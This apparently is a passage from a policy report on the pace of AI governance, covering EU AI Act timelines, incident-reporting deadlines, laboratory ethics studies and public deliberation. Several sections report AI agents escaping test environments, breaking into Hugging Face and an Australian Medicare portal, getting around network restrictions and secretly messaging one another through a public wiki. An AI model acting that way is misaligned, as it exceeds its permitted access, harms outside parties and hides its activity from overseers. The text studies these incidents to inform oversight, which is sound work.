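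When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate AI according to its use. A company selling a system for a high-risk area, such as law enforcement, would have to manage the risks, meet data standards and assess the system against the rules before selling it. Emborg explains in Verfassungsblog that the Act presumed anything outside its defined categories to be low-risk. A general-purpose model has no particular use until somebody gives it one, so the proposal largely missed such models and negotiators had to add them later.

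| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that includes general-purpose models |
| 2024 | The EU adopts the Act |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as law enforcement |
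| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that other safety laws cover |

The Commission got its enforcement powers over general-purpose models more than five years after the proposal. METR's older estimate was that the time horizon of leading models doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 500 over that period.

The high-risk rules, the core of the 2021 proposal, will be the last to apply. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. Officials are now instead enforcing the rules that negotiators added late. Drafting the law early still had some value because it gave negotiators a text to add those rules to.

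The postponement also shows that EU lawmaking is not always slow. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. That was six days before the first of the postponed duties would have begun. But it is probably easier to agree quickly on delaying a duty than on imposing one.

Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists further duties for models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Developers of these models must test them, including by deliberate attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Publishing a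 model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, so an official must check a model's release date to decide which duties apply.

### The parts designed to change quickly

The legislators left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote in consultation with companies and others. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. The EU can revise the code without amending the Act, but the first edition came out on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began.

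There is a good argument for keeping such details out of the Act. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic learned from its own policies that a fixed list of safety requirements goes out of date. Requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort (presumably an illustrative figure), while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Such mistakes are far harder to correct in a law than in a company's own policy.

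The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which triggers the stricter duties, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The Commission can also change this threshold through a delegated act, a rule that changes a less essential part of a law without the full legislative procedure. The Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object and can extend that to six. A capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six.

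The threshold's main weakness is that it counts only training, which a better number would not fix. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that developers can also make a model more capable by using more computing power when it runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. In his example, a capability would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training, but a model trained with 10²⁴, ten times below the EU's line, might match it with enough extra computation in use. Lowering the line to 10²⁴ would catch that model, along with many that pose no special danger.

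The Act partly deals with this by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt this by issuing an alert, or can warn of a specific danger from a model the Commission already supervises. An alert could come much sooner than a new rule, but the experts must first know about the danger, and the companies usually hold the most useful information.

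### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission already had several incidents to look into when its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. On 31 July, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about break-ins by their models before telling the public, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluation and how they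 monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Both sets concerned general compliance with the Act.

Requests about the summer's incidents followed in October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. On 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that article, the companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

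Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. In the 136 days since its announcement, OpenAI had restarted its largest training run, released Astra, and stopped most work on its top models after another escape. The proceedings could still affect OpenAI's later safeguards, but the Commission will be judging the July incident in retrospect.

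The AI Office can evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the office has only around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* American nuclear plants have more resident inspectors than that. The EU also needed months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing after US export-control orders, and an official conceded that this could happen again.

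Enforcement also carries political risk. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and most of the developers concerned are American. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the office needs political backing as well as resources and expertise. SVB's supervisors had powers too, but hesitated to use them partly because they doubted that policymakers would support them.

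### Whether the law applies before release

It is also unclear whether the Act covers what happened in July, since the models were still in testing. The Commission told Soares that developers must manage a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites a Commission official with a narrower account, in which officials will not apply the rules during testing, but the rules become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

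Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on this. The Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market or puts it into service, and a model that hacks a real company during a test has not reached either stage.

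Under the official's version, the rules would apply only once a model has escaped, and by then it is often too late for the regulator to act. A fine could still make other developers more careful, but withdrawing a model from the market would do nothing about a prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never planned to sell. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a company can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He wants regulators to specify which safeguards they can demand, such as no internet access until the developer has fixed a problem.

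People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could get around the exemption for research by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts accepted this argument, the duty to assess risks would apply before anything escaped, and officials could in principle check compliance during development, provided they knew the model existed.

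Internal deployment raises the same difficulty, though the law covers it a little better. Kwon and Casper find that the EU rules probably apply when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, because the exemption for scientific research is narrow. But companies that signed the code owe a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Before that, the main document is a general description of how the company manages safety. The developer also decides for itself whether an internal model has changed enough to need a new assessment, which is a weak check when engineers keep retraining the model and connecting it to other systems.

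### American laws on internal use

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so states have acted first. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both explicitly cover the risks of internal use. Kwon and Casper note that developers must send officials quarterly summaries of those risks. The laws do not define terms such as "extensively" that determine when a duty applies. Officials receive the summaries without the test results behind them, and neither law provides a way to check the summaries independently.

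New York requires developers to register, so its officials will at least know whom to ask, while California protects some employees who report problems. Each provision would be more useful with the other. A register identifies companies but not their internal models, and an employee may be the only person outside management who can tell a regulator that a particular model exists.

Other states' rules and federal bills may add checks later. Illinois's law, SB 315, will require audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress. An earlier federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but Kwon and Casper found that it could be enforced only against systems released outside the company that developed them. By 2028 the Illinois auditors will probably be examining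 models several generations newer than those the legislators had in mind. This gap matters less for an audit than for a fixed technical standard, because auditors can ask new questions each year.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about internal models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, offer a list in four categories:

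- Capabilities: how internal models score on tests of AI research, how they differ from public ones, and what share of internal computing they use.
- Use: which tasks they perform, and whether they typically work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days.
- Safeguards: how the company monitors them, and whether it has tested if a model can consistently fool the monitors.
- Governance: which uses are forbidden, who has access, and what the company will do about worrying behaviour.

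They also ask what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This number would be particularly useful to an overseer. If it falls from 90% to 20% in a year, the company's models are doing much more of the research with much less supervision, even if their test scores have barely changed.

Some disclosures carry risks. News that a company had moved most of its computing power to internal models could lead its competitors to do the same, and details of its monitoring could help a model or a thief evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They suggest reporting test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This handles rapid change better than a calendar deadline alone, because a company that updates its models more often must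 also report more often.

However, their definition covers models that a company uses for important tasks, such as research, writing training data or evaluating other models. It does not clearly cover a prototype that is only being tested, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. A regulator who adopted the list would also need to ask about models under evaluation and whether the company's monitoring covers them. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover them in June 2026.

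### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Incident reporting is the part of the law closest to real time, because an event triggers it rather than a calendar date. The EU Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code makes this specific by giving signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours once its law takes effect in January 2027.

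One of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 shows how much such deadlines could achieve. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Whether 10 September would have met each deadline depends on when in August OpenAI found out:

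| Rule | Deadline | Due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Due if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 6 August | 5 September |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |

OpenAI would have missed New York's and the EU code's deadlines no matter when in August it learned of the access. It would have met California's only if it had learned on 26 August or later.

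Even perfect compliance with the strictest rule would have left a long delay, because these deadlines all start when the company becomes aware, and OpenAI did not know about the access for at least 44 days. A 72-hour limit would have saved between 7 and 37 of the 84 days. To shorten the remaining delay, legislators would have to require companies to monitor their agents well enough to notice such access sooner.

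The comparison also makes the laws look stronger than they are, because none of them would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Developers send these reports to authorities in California, New York or the EU. California's definition of a reportable incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise such risks. Access to a government portal probably falls outside it unless someone was hurt or the agent deceived OpenAI in this way.

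The EU's definition has already caused trouble. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, although the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

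OpenAI did file a report on another case. Between 11 May and 2 July, its agents used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The Commission confirmed in September that it had received the report but would not say when. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the case without undue delay, or whether it did so before the researchers found the edits.

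Shorter deadlines can make reports less reliable. OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its agents had been doing, so a report written within 72 hours would probably have lacked detail and might have been wrong. The EU code addresses this by asking for a short initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. A regulator can respond to the first report without treating it as a full explanation.

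Requiring reports only after serious harm creates a worse blind spot. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board inside the company, two weeks before the first leak from Hugging Face. Nobody had yet suffered the kind of harm that triggers most reporting rules. A rule that also covered near misses, such as agents getting around a network restriction, could have alerted a regulator to the problem while there was still time to ask about it. But companies would have to file many more reports, and an office of 125 people would have to read them.

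### Legislating early or late

Legislators may regulate the wrong thing if they act early, but waiting may mean they act too late. This is the Collingridge dilemma applied to law, and Amodei describes how Anthropic tried to deal with it. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or cause harm autonomously, but did not know what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law written then could have imposed pointless requirements while missing the most important risks.

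Anthropic therefore supported transparency first. Developers would disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, and legislators would use that evidence to write narrower rules later. The company backed laws in California, New York and Illinois for this reason. By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence was sufficient, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He wanted outside testers to examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

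Amodei's account is reasonable about the past. The EU's experience supports it, since the Commission's careful 2021 proposal missed the technology that soon mattered most. But Amodei heads a company that the rules would bind, and companies have an interest in rules that arrive late. He concedes that even the early actions policymakers were taking by mid-2026 were at least a year behind the technology.

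A policy of waiting for evidence works only if legislators can act quickly once they have it. Suppose they had started in June 2026, when Amodei judged the evidence sufficient. At the pace of the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which took 51 months from the original proposal to the first duties, testing would become compulsory in September 2030. At the pace of the EU's 2026 amendment, it would become compulsory in February 2027. While they wait for evidence, legislators could usefully draft the law it might justify.

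The proposal's strongest power applies to deployment, so it might not cover much of the harm a model does during a test, as OpenAI's prototype did a month after the essay. Amodei also suggests that government-approved private organisations could do the testing. They would be more independent than Boeing's own staff were, but a regulator that leaves technical work to others can again lose the ability to check it. Drugs, another of his comparisons, typically take seven to eight years to get through regulators. An AI company usually holds the lead for about seven weeks, so legislators would have to give an AI agency similar authority to a drug regulator's but make it work much faster.

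Amodei also accepts, however, that there is a case for slow lawmaking, because governments have grave powers and usually should not use them hastily. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, argues that slow democratic procedures reveal risks that hurried governments overlook. Her examples are China's COVID-tracking apps, whose false positives trapped people in lockdown, and the EU's long debate over the AI Act, which produced protections against bias. The second example is weaker than she suggests, because the debate began with a text that left out general-purpose AI.

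Durability may be a better argument for slow laws. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Issuing the order did not require a vote in Congress, so his successor could revoke it without one less than 15 months later. Developers who plan several years ahead have little reason to build systems around a rule that one person can cancel. The EU took far longer to set its threshold, but no single official can remove it.

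Under delegation, elected legislators set the aims and limits, and an agency adjusts the details. Enow would let standing expert bodies make technical decisions within such limits, subject to audit and review. According to Emborg in Verfassungsblog, the think tank The Future Society wanted an AI Office that continuously examined the most important developers and could order interim measures in an emergency.

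The negotiators disagreed about how much power to delegate to the Commission. The Commission's proposal would have let it change only the specific uses within each high-risk area, while the Parliament proposed letting the Commission add and remove whole areas. The broader power would have let the Commission respond much sooner to an unforeseen technology, but it would also have let unelected officials extend heavy duties to an entire industry. The final Act is closer to the narrower version.

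Flexible rules also make it harder for companies to know what the law will require next year. The EU's large public investment in AI doesn't seem to answer this objection, because a company with a subsidy still doesn't know which rules will apply to its product. Emborg thinks the investment mostly does answer it. The veto over delegated acts is a better answer to the democratic objection, although the Parliament and the Council may struggle to judge a technical change within three months.

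Allowing time for a veto before the rule takes effect also causes a delay that may be too long in an emergency. For such cases, legislators could adopt the short emergency stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for supervisors, and let a court or parliament decide whether to extend it.

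## Ethical reflection in laboratories and public deliberation

Legislators who wait for evidence assume that people can understand a technology while there is still time to change it. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought this kind of understanding comes too late. In the preface to his *Philosophy of Right* (1820), he wrote that the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, takes flight only at dusk. He meant that philosophers can explain a way of life only once it has grown old, when they can no longer say how to improve it. If the same is true of AI development, overseers might collect plenty of information without making sense of it in time.

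Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, found that skilled people often reflect in the middle of a task. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he used this finding to argue against the idea that professionals mostly apply theory they learned earlier, but it also partly answers Hegel. In one of his cases, an architecture student cannot fit a school onto a sloping site. Her teacher draws over her plans, tries another layout, notices how it affects the rest of the building, and revises his idea of the problem. Schön called this reflection-in-action. It has to happen while action can still make a difference, a period he thought could last minutes or months depending on the work.

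Hegel and Schön could both be right, because Hegel was writing about whole societies and Schön mainly about individuals at work. An engineer can notice that a scoring rule rewards cheating without having any idea what AI will do to society. But Schön's cases don't show that an institution can reflect in this way. The architect who sees the problem can also change the drawing, whereas a person who notices a problem in a company often has to persuade somebody else to act on it. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, on-call staff understood roughly what the agents were doing, while the leaders responsible for incidents did not even know about the message board.

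Wynne (2011) observes in *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa* that scientists question their own work all the time, but usually informally and among close colleagues, and that they learn in training to treat some assumptions as beyond question. Some researchers have tried to widen these conversations by putting an outsider in the laboratory.

### Working in the middle of research

Governments used to assess new technologies mainly by forecasting their likely effects. The US Office of Technology Assessment, for example, did this for Congress until 1995. *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, 2006) described two weaknesses of this approach. The forecasts were uncertain, and the assessors treated a technology as a finished product that then affects society. In practice, people make choices about a technology throughout its development.

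In 2002, David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed an alternative called real-time technology assessment. Social researchers would join a research programme and study it as it ran. They would look at how society had handled comparable technologies, map who was working on what, track changes in the views of the public and other interested groups, and assess possible effects with those groups. The scientists would hear the results while they could still use them. At an AI company, such a team might examine the scoring rules for a reinforcement learning run.

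Fisher and colleagues focus on the scientists' own decisions. They compare the development of a technology to a river. Upstream, governments and funders decide what research to authorise. Midstream, scientists and engineers decide how to carry it out. Downstream, people decide whether to adopt the results. The comparison is partly a response to the Collingridge dilemma, because midstream, some results are already coming in while researchers are still adjusting their objectives.

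They call their approach midstream modulation. They took the word "modulation" from Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of technology, who thought research had so much momentum that anyone trying to govern it could do little more than adjust what was already happening. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, which applied the idea to pandemic research, describes three steps. At first, researchers' assumptions influence their work without their noticing. Then they become aware of this influence, and finally they may deliberately change what they do. For instance, engineers might score a model only on whether it finishes its tasks, because that is easy to automate, and so unintentionally reward cheating. Once they recognise the effect, they can decide whether to keep the rule.

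### Twelve weeks in a laboratory

Erik Fisher developed a method for this during 33 months in an engineering laboratory, then tried it in other laboratories through the Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) project. His report to the US National Science Foundation, which funded the project, describes 30 studies in 13 countries. The laboratories worked on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields. In each one, someone from the social sciences or humanities worked alongside the researchers, ideally for 12 weeks, and asked about their decisions as they made them.

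The main tool was a sheet of paper with four boxes:

- Opportunity: what situation calls for a decision?
- Considerations: what bears on the decision, such as cost, safety or a supervisor's wishes?
- Alternatives: what could the researcher do?
- Outcome: what did the researcher choose?

The investigator and the researcher filled in the sheet together, usually many times. In *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*, Stavrianakis, one of the investigators, recalls taking out a blank sheet more than a hundred times at a laboratory in Basel.

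He also recounts an example Fisher used to train the investigators. A doctoral student had complained that an experimental material was "messy", but had not been looking for a replacement because the laboratory's director had specified that material. Fisher kept asking what was wrong with it and what else might work. After a few weeks they settled on a material that was better for both the experiment and the environment, and it opened a new line of research for the whole laboratory.

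Many scientists at first denied that they had any decisions to discuss. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2011) quotes a laboratory director who told an investigator, "We don't really make decisions around here." A participant in the study later exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!"

By the end, 93% of the studies had found that researchers saw their work differently, and 66% had recorded practical changes in procedures or research directions. The investigators were free to ignore the four-box protocol, and some did, which allows a comparison. Fisher's percentages imply these numbers:

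| Use of the protocol to structure conversations | Studies | Studies that recorded changes in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain this pattern. If 20 studies with changes were scattered at random among the 30, the probability that all 20 would be among the 22 that used the protocol is

C(22, 20) / C(30, 20) ≈ 1 in 130,000

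where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. But nobody assigned the protocol at random. An investigator in a friendly laboratory may have found it easier both to use the sheet and to get people to change something. The investigators also recorded the changes themselves, after spending weeks trying to encourage them, so they were hardly neutral judges of their own influence.

*What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) gives the most detailed account of how an investigator assessed the effects. Schuurbiers studied eight doctoral students in molecular biology, four in the Netherlands and four in Arizona. He interviewed all eight at the beginning and end, but spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratories following only four of them, using the other four as controls. This is a better design than only asking participants whether they enjoyed the experience, but the sample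 is very small, and his evidence of learning comes mostly from conversations with the four he followed.

Some of the changes across the project were technical. One laboratory cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process. After the option came up in a protocol session, a researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates switched from the wet part of the cycle to the dry part, where he found much more sticking. Other changes concerned safety. Schuurbiers told a laboratory meeting that people were opening cupboards with the gloves they had used to handle a toxic chemical. This started an argument about safety rules in general, and within days several members were wearing their lab coats again, following a rule that people had been ignoring.

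In another laboratory, a researcher stopped putting nanomaterials in the ordinary rubbish and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste, but the group couldn't settle the question. He said the discussion might have been a "waste of time", since it had slowed his research without a clear benefit. He later worked with the investigator on an article arguing that such discussions are still worth having, because they can reveal gaps in policy that a laboratory cannot fill by itself.

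These changes came within weeks and sometimes days, largely because the students answering the questions could also act on the answers, much as Schön's architect could. It is less clear how long the changes lasted. A year and a half after one of the studies, the laboratory's director told Fisher and Guston's project that some changes had "stuck" and others had not. He suspected that changes lasted when they suited a student's own research interests.

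### Whether the aims of research changed

Better materials and cleaner habits do not change a laboratory's purpose. Stavrianakis objects that the protocol kept the conversation within the scientists' existing norms. In Basel he worked with Giovanni, a researcher developing a way to produce an antibiotic against resistant infections. Drug companies were investing little in antibiotics at the time. When the two filled in the box for alternatives, Giovanni suggested approaching cosmetics companies, because the drug also worked against acne. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave him a copy, hoping he would think further about this shift from saving lives to treating acne. About a week later, Giovanni told him that a large pharmaceutical company had hired him.

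In Stavrianakis's view, Giovanni already understood his situation well. The sheet helped him describe his options but gave neither him nor the investigator a reason to question the aims. The investigator in effect reflected Giovanni's own thinking back to him, which is a limited role for a supposed collaborator.

Schuurbiers had hoped for more second-order learning, in which people question their goals and the assumptions behind them. In first-order learning, they only get better at achieving the goals they already have. One student had to choose between inserting a human gene and a mouse gene into a micro-organism. He discussed only technical considerations with his supervisors, but admitted to Schuurbiers that he had a moral reservation about putting "a piece of human in a micro-organism". By then he had already decided to use the mouse gene.

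All eight students Schuurbiers followed also said that research benefits society, but they had trouble saying how their own projects would. They argued that demands for social usefulness would hold science back, and that researchers should be free to follow their curiosity. But private organisations with practical aims funded most of their projects. When Schuurbiers asked how anyone should choose which research to fund, the students began to see the tension in their position. He counts this as second-order learning, although no experiment changed as a result.

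At a workshop in 2010, Fisher told Schuurbiers that he needed to know why such reflection mattered, and that he would care if it had consequences. He also had doubts about his own project. Stavrianakis quotes him worrying that "we're simply doing the modern project better", that is, helping scientists pursue the same ends more efficiently.

Fisher and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2006. They wrote that greater awareness might not clearly change what people did, and that such change was not its immediate purpose. People have to notice that they are making choices before they can make them differently. They also accepted that opportunities to change the direction of research might be few, and that their method would work best alongside public engagement and other kinds of assessment.

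This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the method harder to test, because a study in which nothing changes can always count as preparation. A habit of reflection that improves decisions in five years is also little help to an overseer who has 60 days.

Schuurbiers also concedes that the investigator is a guest with no authority, so sharp criticism could end the collaboration. Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein report that scientists tend to treat these investigators either as hostile outsiders or as insiders who have taken the laboratory's side. Evaluators inside AI companies are in a similar position, and the companies have far more money at stake than a university laboratory.

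Even so, the protocol might be useful at an AI company for decisions like the one OpenAI's responders faced on 27 June. Filling in the sheet would have taken a few minutes, and in the third box they would have had to write down an alternative to letting the evaluation continue, such as cutting the agents off from the shared service. They might still have made the same choice. The sheet also would not have led them to ask whether OpenAI should be training models to break into computers at all, because they could not have acted on the answer.

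### When the public changes what scientists study

Wynne thinks the aims of research will change only if funders and other powerful institutions reflect as well. His example is the British controversy over genetically modified (GM) crops. From about 1996 to 2004, campaigners opposed the crops, and some destroyed field trials. The government organised a public debate called *GM Nation?*, along with a scientific review and an economic review.

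In April 2004 a panel of experts convened by the main public funder of British plant science published a review that repeatedly mentioned public concerns, including the concern that a few companies were gaining control of the food chain. The panel recommended giving more priority to crop research that did not involve genetic modification, and a new programme began moving money to such research in 2007. This changed which experiments laboratories carried out, which no STIR investigator could have done while working inside a laboratory.

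Wynne credits this mainly to what he calls uninvited engagement, meaning protest that no official had asked for. He was one of the social scientists who interpreted the public's concerns at the time, so he may overrate the influence of such interpretations, though the review's own references to public concerns support him. The review came about eight years after the controversy began, and the programme three years after that. The GM protests led to a larger change than the STIR studies did, but it took about a decade rather than weeks, and companies had already developed the crops and sold them elsewhere by then.

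### How long organised deliberation takes

Organised deliberation can be much faster. In a citizens' assembly, officials choose members of the public by lottery so that they roughly resemble the population. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion over five months, from November 2016 to April 2017, and recommended changing the constitution. Politicians and campaigners took another thirteen months to bring the change to a referendum, where voters approved it in May 2018.

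Taiwan has used online tools to involve more people in less time. In its vTaiwan process, people post short statements about an issue and vote on each other's, but cannot reply to them. The software, Polis, groups participants by how they vote and highlights statements that win support in every group. This makes arguments less rewarding and helps officials find points of agreement. A consultation on the ride-hailing company Uber ran for about four weeks in 2015, and new rules followed in 2016.

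Taiwan's government later applied a similar approach to AI. In March 2024 it sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected around 450 people, who spent a day discussing online scams, including advertisements with fake videos of celebrities. In July, less than four months after the discussion, the legislature passed a law that makes platforms verify their advertisers. The government already wanted to act against scams, though, and few voters were likely to object.

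AI companies can respond faster still, because they can change their own models without a vote. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the popular statements into a set of principles, called a constitution, and trained a small model on it. They named the method Collective Constitutional AI.

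About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. A model trained on it was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's constitution and showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products, but it drew on the project when it added a principle about disability rights for its Claude 3 models in 2024.

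In August 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries about how its models should behave and compared the answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out their intended behaviour. It found that people largely agreed with the document, and it revised some passages where they did not.

Microsoft chose an older method in September 2026, when it opened its draft code for AI models to public comment for six weeks. A comment period is easier to run than an assembly, and people can object to particular sentences before the company adopts them. However, those who comment are rarely a fair sample of the public, since companies and campaign groups have staff to read drafts and most people do not.

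| Process | Time for public input | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | 5 months | The constitution, 13 months later |
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | About 4 weeks online | Transport rules, the following year |
| Taiwan's assembly on online scams, 2024 | 1 day | A law, within 4 months |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Part of one year | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude 3 |
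| Microsoft's draft code, 2026 | 6 weeks | For Microsoft to decide after the comments |

The company exercises were fast, but they gave the public less power than Ireland's process did. Ireland's government had to put a constitutional change to all its voters, who could have rejected it, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each chose the questions and remained free to ignore the answers. The companies also asked the public how a model should behave with its users, but not how fast to develop the next one.

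### How quickly the UN panel can report

Governments that want advice on AI from scientists rather than citizens can turn to the UN's scientific panel, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Its main task is to write a yearly summary of the evidence that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack in September 2026.

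A yearly report is far too slow for a particular training run, and even the brief took 70 days. But for the first 44 of those days, OpenAI and the outside investigators had not published their detailed reports. To report much sooner, the panel would have needed earlier access to the evidence, which it has no power to demand from a company.

Its advantage is that it reaches every government at once, including those without their own testing institute. A brief on what caused one incident can still be useful to them months later, because other developers may be using the same training methods.

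### Questions the public can answer in time

Public deliberation is best suited to questions about values, limits and acceptable risks. Examples include whether companies should be free to test hacking agents on internet-connected networks, and how much risk to outsiders is acceptable in exchange for better medicine or stronger cyber defence. People can answer these questions without reading a model's logs, and a good answer will probably still apply after the next few models are released.

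Assemblies can also answer before anything goes wrong. An assembly that begins after the first sign of trouble delays the response by its whole length, and five months is more than twice the 60 days OpenAI had. If the assembly has finished beforehand, it adds no delay, and the people handling the incident can apply a limit the public has already set.

Public deliberation is poorly suited to dealing with a flaw in a current training run. Finding the flaw requires confidential records and technical skill, and fixing it may take only hours. Even the three specialists who investigated the Hugging Face attack struggled with the records, so a hundred citizens meeting at weekends would have had little chance of understanding them. The public has an interest in how such flaws affect them, but they have to rely on engineers, and whoever supervises them, for the repair.

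Many decisions require both technical estimates and value judgments. Before a company releases a model as good at hacking as Astra, engineers have to estimate how many dangerous requests would get through the safeguards and how much harm they could do. The public should decide whether that harm is worth accepting so that defenders can use the model. An assembly could set a limit on that harm in advance, though its members would have to trust the people who measure it.

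An assembly, like legislators who act early, may not foresee the right question. One held in 2025 might have discussed chatbots and jobs at length without considering that 1,200 agents might leave one another messages. People may also change their minds when a risk stops being hypothetical.

A permanent body could help with both problems. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, which chooses topics for new citizens' assemblies and follows up on their recommendations. A similar council for AI could keep a trained group of citizens ready to meet for a weekend when a new kind of risk appeared. That would be quick enough to influence some decisions about release or internal use, provided developers told the council about the risk before deciding.

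## Pausing or slowing development: recombinant DNA and frontier AI

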